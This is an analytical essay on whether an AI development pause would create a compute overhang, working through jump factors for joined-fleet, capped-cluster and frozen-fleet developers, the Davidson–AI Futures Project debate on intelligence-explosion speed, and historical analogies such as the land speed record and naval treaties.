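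Whether this work has to wait until the pause ends depends on what the limit counts. Regulators have usually counted pre-training and post-training compute together. A limit at the old record would then prevent further training of the record model, but a developer could still add reinforcement learning to a slightly smaller one. A limit on the new model's own training would also not account for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, so it would help weaker developers catch up more than it would advance the frontier.

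### More compute for each answer

A developer can also improve results without further training by running a model for longer on each problem or having it make several attempts. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 solved 74 percent of AIME problems with a single attempt. Its score rose to 83 percent when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93 percent when a separate scoring method ranked 1,000 attempts. The last gain is partly due to the scoring method, so it doesn't measure the effect of compute alone.

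Repeated attempts work best when somebody can check the answers. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 44 independent attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one correct solution. But without a way to recognize a correct solution, the developer doesn't know which of the 44 to use.

The size of the fleet limits how widely a developer can use more compute per answer. If the fleet is frozen and already busy, a developer that uses ten times as much compute on each answer can give only a tenth as many. If the fleet has grown 16-fold, the developer can use 16 times as much on every answer without turning customers away. In either case, it could use 1,000 times the usual compute on a few valuable questions, such as those in its own research.

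The delay is mostly the time the model takes to write its answer. At 100 tokens a second, a model needs almost three hours to write a million tokens and more than a day to write ten million. With enough chips, many attempts run in parallel take no longer than one. Software that lets a model search the web or run code can add to the gains. Epoch AI's examples are OpenAI's o3, which performs much better with tools, and Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models better at programming without additional training.

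Most proposed pauses allow inference, so developers would keep making improvements that don't need a larger training run. Customers would see better results during the pause, and few of these gains would be left to add to any jump in capability afterwards.

Some of the compute used to generate answers can still benefit later training runs, because developers can use the answers as training data. Using the stronger GPT-4o to generate synthetic data for the phi-4 model took the equivalent of about 25 percent of phi-4's pre-training budget. During a pause, a developer could use idle chips to produce and check such data for its next run. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as part of training, but the Biden administration's executive order didn't.

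### The exchange over *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow progress in AI software while the supply of compute keeps growing. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the accumulated compute could make AI progress extremely fast if the agreement failed. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

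Davidson takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project. In its supplement on takeoff, the world's compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. The project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The speed-up is therefore

5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute).

Three years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year come to 2.1, which Davidson rounds to a factor of 100 by 2033. He then adds one more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2, for another factor of about 100 by 2040. Each order of magnitude multiplies speed by 5, so the speed-up is 5² = 25 in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 in 2040, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

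The arithmetic is correct, but the figure for 2040 depends heavily on the growth rate after 2034. The table uses unrounded growth and adds a column for the square-root rule in Gan's model, where 100 times as much compute makes research only 10 times as fast.

| When the agreement fails | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up, 5x per tenfold | One year's progress takes | Speed-up, square-root rule |
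|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 126x | 29 | 12 days | 11 |
| 2040, growth of 0.1 a year | 2,500x | 240 | 1.5 days | 50 |
| 2040, growth of 0.2 a year | 10,000x | 625 | 14 hours | 100 |
| 2040, growth of 0.3 a year | 40,000x | 1,600 | 5 hours | 200 |

In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A uses permits to limit compute growth to one doubling a year. That is 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the top of the range in the supplement.

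Davidson's conclusion also requires that AI systems can do nearly all of the research. If people still had to choose and interpret the experiments, extra chips would soon sit idle while they did so. Plan A stops software progress when AI systems are close to this point, so the assumption is reasonable in that scenario. It doesn't fit a pause that started in 2026, when OpenAI's agents still needed human help with most longer tasks. For a 24-month pause in which compute grew 16-fold, the same rule would give a speed-up of about sevenfold, but only if AI systems had taken over research by the end of the pause.

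Developers would also have to switch the chips to research almost immediately, although many of the chips would be in use serving customers. If only a tenth of the expected compute were available, the speed-up would be a fifth as large, or 125 instead of 625 in 2040.

The weakest premise is that every part of the work speeds up equally. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that if a week passes between an attempt and its result, more compute can't deliver the result sooner. Another pointed out that models learn difficult new skills through retraining, which is far slower than generating ideas. Suppose that 5 percent of the original year, or 18 days, goes to steps that can't be shortened. In 2033, with the other steps 25 times as fast, the explosion would take about 32 days, an 11-fold speed-up. In 2040, with those steps 625 times as fast, it would take about 19 days,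 a 19-fold speed-up. The compute added between 2033 and 2040 would then save less than two weeks.

We don't know how large the fixed part would be. AI researchers might find ways to learn from shorter runs, and they could try many ideas in parallel. But a full-size pre-training run takes at least several days, so an explosion that required even a few such runs in sequence could not finish in a day.

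The AI Futures Project knew about this problem before it published the plan, because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. The plan lets compute grow because safer methods may need more of it. For example, a large model that reasons in readable text is easier to supervise than a smaller, more efficient one that reasons in internal numbers nobody can read. The project accepts that the extra compute could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no slowdown at all. Its main answer is that both countries would arrange for most of the compute to be destroyed if the agreement broke down, so the chips behind Davidson's speed-up would no longer exist. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's roundup, a member of the team estimated about a 50 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040.

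Research would still speed up if the chips survived, and the stored software would still exist. Under the plan, companies can study new algorithms and must publish them, but a joint body decides which ones they may use. If the agreement failed, a developer could adopt the prohibited ones immediately. The gains from better algorithms and additional chips multiply, so methods that were 10 times as efficient would turn 100 times the compute into 1,000 times the effective compute.

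Davidson prefers to start by restricting chips and allowing slow progress in software. If that proved wrong, governments could permit more data centers later, although building them would take years. Reversing the AI Futures Project's approach would mean destroying valuable data centers and chip factories. In the discussion of its launch post, the project listed a variant that relies mainly on limiting compute among about five plans that could compete with its own. Davidson is also unsure which approach is safer. He thinks that if an explosion would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, a faster one adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the chips built during the pause could cause one.

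## The limits combined in three worked cases

Chips, data centers, networks and time all limit the same training run, so their effects multiply. The jump factor is the product of three ratios:

jump factor = (chips after ÷ chips before) × (utilization after ÷ utilization before) × (duration after ÷ duration before).

The number of chips in the new run, in H100-equivalents, is

chips after = the smaller of (fleet × run share) and (the most chips that can work on one run).

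Taking logarithms converts the jump factor into time:

years of trend growth = ln(jump factor) ÷ ln 5.

The lag behind the trend is the length of the pause minus this result. The cases below leave out any better algorithms the developer has stored up.

### Three developers after 24 months

The hypothetical developer enters the pause with 1 million H100-equivalents and trains its largest model on 200,000 of them, or 20 percent. For a rough comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios. If they were Nvidia GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the run used at least 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 14 percent of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The hypothetical run therefore uses a realistic number of chips, but 20 percent may be a somewhat high share of the fleet. A developer starting from 14 percent would have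 more chips left to move.

When the pause ends, the developer raises its run share to 80 percent, four times the old share. This assumption is generous, because a developer with a fleet divided like Anthropic's could reach only 66 percent without taking chips from customers. To reach 80 percent, it would have to turn some customers away. Utilization stays at 35 percent and the run again lasts 100 days.

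With a joined fleet, the developer's chips have grown 2.2x a year, and all of them can work on one run. This rate is a little lower than the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for the computing power of chips sold each quarter, because demand could be weaker during a pause. The fleet reaches 4.84 million H100-equivalents, and 3.87 million of them train the new model. The jump factor is 19.4.

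In the capped-cluster case, the fleet has grown just as much, but only 1 million H100-equivalents can work together, about as many as OpenAI has at Abilene. The jump factor is 5. Raising the run share barely helps, because 20 percent of the larger fleet is already 968,000 chips. The developer could train almost four models of this size at once, but could not train a single model four times as large.

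In the frozen-fleet case, construction stopped during the pause, so the developer still has 1 million H100-equivalents. It uses 800,000 of them for the run, which gives a jump factor of 4. It could have started the same run the day before the pause began, so the pause added nothing to the overhang.

| | Joined fleet | Capped cluster | Frozen fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 3.87 million | 1 million | 800,000 |
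| Jump factor | 19.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Size of the run | 1.2e28 FLOP | 3e27 FLOP | 2.4e27 FLOP |
| Share of the 25x trend | 77 percent | 20 percent | 16 percent |
| Years of trend growth | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Lag behind the trend | 2 months | 12 months | 14 months |

Only the joined-fleet case produces a clear leap, close to the catch-up model that Stein-Perlman described for AI Impacts. The other two cases fall about halfway between that model and his resumption model.

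The 25x trend is also hard to meet, since a developer that never paused would need 103 percent of such a fleet to reach it with 100-day runs. A rival with the same fleet that had also raised its run share to 80 percent would be training models the same size as the joined-fleet developer's.

An 80 percent share is least plausible with a frozen fleet, because only 200,000 H100-equivalents would remain for customers and experiments. The joined-fleet developer would still have 968,000 left, nearly as many as it owned before the pause, though its customers would probably need more by then. If the frozen-fleet developer used a 50 percent share instead, its jump factor would be 2.5 and its lag would be 17 months.

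### From the end of the pause to release

The calendar below assumes that the pause allowed training runs up to the old record of 6e26 FLOP. The developer needs two weeks to move chips into the run and test the cluster. It spends 10 days on a trial one tenth as large as the main run, using the same chips, and another 10 days studying the results and correcting faults. Post-training takes 30 days. Release comes 45 days after internal use begins, about as fast as OpenAI managed with GPT-6 Astra.

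| Stage | Joined fleet | Capped cluster | Frozen fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips and testing the cluster | Days 1–14 | Days 1–14 | Days 1–14 |
| Trial run and corrections | Days 15–34 | During the pause | During the pause |
| Main run | Days 35–134 | Days 15–114 | Days 15–114 |
| Post-training | Days 135–164 | Days 115–144 | Days 115–144 |
| Internal use begins | Day 165 | Day 145 | Day 145 |
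| Release | Day 210 | Day 190 | Day 190 |
| Next larger run | Day 135, with a third more chips | When a larger site opens or the developer links several | After about a year, when the first new buildings open |

The joined-fleet developer has to wait until the pause ends to run its trial, because the trial takes a tenth of the main run's compute, or 1.2e27 FLOP, which is about twice the old record. The other two developers' trials take 3e26 FLOP or less, so they can finish them during the pause. If the pause had limited runs to the size of GPT-4, all three would have to wait.

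By day 35 the trend has risen from 25 to 29 times the old record, so the joined-fleet developer is 3 months behind instead of 2. The developer also can't repeat its jump in scale, because it has already moved most of its chips. If its fleet keeps growing 2.2x a year, the run it starts on day 135 is about 26 times the old record. The trend has reached 45 times by then, so the developer is about 4 months behind and its lag is growing.

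The frozen-fleet developer falls behind much faster. For about a year, it can start a larger run of the same length only by using its last 200,000 chips. By the end of that year, it is 26 months behind the trend. Large additions to the fleet would take even longer, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build.

Customers of the joined-fleet developer would get no model between the old record and one trained with 19 times as much compute, unless the developer also released its trial model. With the same time for post-training and testing, the trial model could come out around day 100. Outside researchers would then have more than three months with a model of about twice the old size before the large one came out.

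### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new jump factor. The pause still lasts 24 months.

| Change | Joined fleet | Capped cluster | Frozen fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fleet grows 1.5x a year | 9 | 5 | Does not apply |
| Fleet grows 4x a year | 64 | 5 | Does not apply |
| Run share stays at 20 percent | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1 |
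| Run share rises to 50 percent | 12.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Run lasts 30 days | 5.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Run lasts 200 days | 39 | 10 | 8 |

The joined-fleet developer loses 12 months of trend growth if construction is frozen, 10 months if it keeps the old run share, 10 months under a cap of 1 million chips, and 9 months if the run lasts 30 days. If failures in such a large cluster cut utilization from 35 to 23 percent, the jump factor would be 12.7 and the developer would lose only 3 months.

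Fleet growth has the widest plausible range of any input. The jump factor is 4 if the fleet is frozen and 64 if it grows 4x a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. A jump of 64 would, however, require 12.8 million H100-equivalents in one run. The terms of a pause affect fleet growth more directly than any other input, since they determine whether construction can continue. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so 2.2x a year is a cautious rate for a pause that doesn't restrict construction or sales.

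Once the cluster is capped, fleet growth and run share no longer affect the result, and only a longer run, better utilization or a higher cap can make the model's training larger. The cap of 1 million is already low for companies with the largest sites. In June, Epoch AI expected the record to reach 2 million in October 2027, at Google's Goodnight site, which would allow a jump factor of 10. A site as large as Meta's Hyperion would allow 18.5, nearly as much as a joined fleet. The cap of 1 million better fits a developer whose chips are spread over many smaller sites and who cannot yet train across them.

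The length of the pause affects the results most. The table shows how far each developer would be from the trend, with the cap still at 1 million chips.

| Length of pause | Trend | Joined fleet | Capped cluster | Frozen fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2x | 7 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | 5x | 4 months ahead | Level | 2 months behind |
| 24 months | 25x | 2 months behind | 12 months behind | 14 months behind |
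| 48 months | 625x | 14 months behind | 36 months behind | 38 months behind |

A developer could come out of a six-month pause ahead of the trend because moving chips into training gives a fourfold increase in training compute at any time, whereas the trend spreads that increase over time. The developer could have overshot the trend in the same way without a pause. A short pause would cause such a jump only if it gave developers a new reason to take chips from customers and experiments, such as a race to release first.

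Moving chips works only once, however, so it matters less the longer the pause lasts. For the joined-fleet developer,

lag in months = 6.1 × years of pause − 10.3.

It can return to the trend after any pause shorter than about 20 months, and each further year leaves it another 6 months behind.

In Gan's model of research as a whole, starting a 12-month pause a year later doubles the progress lost, because research speed has doubled by then. The developer finishes at about month 27 instead of month 23.

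Gan's model also implies that catching up quickly need not be dangerous. It separates the risk of having an AI model of a given strength, which accumulates over time, from the risk of each advance. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative risk while the developer waits with a fairly safe model, but then subtracts 0.201 because the developer spends less time at the more dangerous stages that follow. A pause that begins later than about month 13 raises the total instead. The result assumes that the risk of an advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If it rises faster, as people who worry about an overhang suspect, the quick catch-up could add more risk than it removes.

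### What other technologies did after a pause

The three cases are based on arithmetic, and no AI developer has yet come out of a pause long enough to test them. The closest thing to a historical check is Jeffrey Heninger's search for overhang in other technologies, which found no good example.

He took his graphs from a database of 135 technologies, mostly with their costs and quantities produced, and from 21 case studies of record performance. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

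| Technology | What happened | Why it is a poor example of overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Stalled in 1939, then rose very fast from 1963 to 1965 | It did not quite return to the trend, and soon stalled again |
| Optical fiber | Stalled, then returned to its trend | The next generation needed three technical changes at once, so nothing external caused the delay |
| Particle accelerators | Alternated between slow and fast growth | Old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them |
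| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition from 1920 to 1933 | He found no comparable cost data, and people drank less afterwards than before |

The land speed record remains the best partial match. The delay was long partly because private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when jet airliners entered service. Heninger also noted that few people put much money into these cars, and that someone might have tried a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

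He also pointed to nuclear power, where stricter rules reversed a long fall in construction costs. People who want looser rules think costs could fall tenfold, but they don't expect the millionfold drop that would follow if the industry returned to its 1960s trend.

A commenter on his article proposed another candidate. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleship construction until 1936, and a few years later the United States built warships very quickly. Counting a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-size one, the commenter calculated that the US carrier fleet grew from 7.3 to 61.2 during the Second World War, or 8.4-fold. Aircraft had improved during the years of restriction, which made the new carriers far more useful.

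Heninger found data on total naval tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with supply ships and were wrong by a factor of 10 in places. The writer also argued that the war explained the carriers, because the United States would have built many in any conflict with Japan. Heninger concluded that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, so the case is weak evidence about overhang.

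These histories resemble different parts of the AI problem. Carriers had to be built after the restrictions ended, as data centers would be after a freeze on construction. Their 8.4-fold growth over about four years of war averages only 1.7x a year. Jet engines are more like chips that serve AI users during a pause, but a developer that already controls its chips can probably move them to training within weeks. It also has far more to gain than the builder of a racing car.

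A reader's comment on AI Impacts suggests that many technologies may never develop an overhang because their bottleneck is research, which stops during a pause, while the bottleneck for AI might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. That is a factor of 2.2 over 24 months, so falling prices could supply only a small part of the joined-fleet developer's factor of 19.4.

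Heninger's negative result is evidence only against the joined-fleet case. He looked for technologies that returned to their old trend, and a developer with a frozen fleet or a capped cluster would not return to it, because its runs would grow four- or fivefold and still be a year or more behind. Even against the joined-fleet case the evidence is fairly weak, since outside events have rarely stopped a technology while its main input kept improving.

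His observation that governments seldom lift a ban completely may matter more. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and a year later strict guidelines replaced the halt. If a regulator similarly replaced an AI pause with a rule limiting each new run to five times the size of the last, the first runs in all three cases would be nearly the same size. The joined-fleet developer would have a jump factor of 5 instead of 19.4, and most of its chips would be free for other work.
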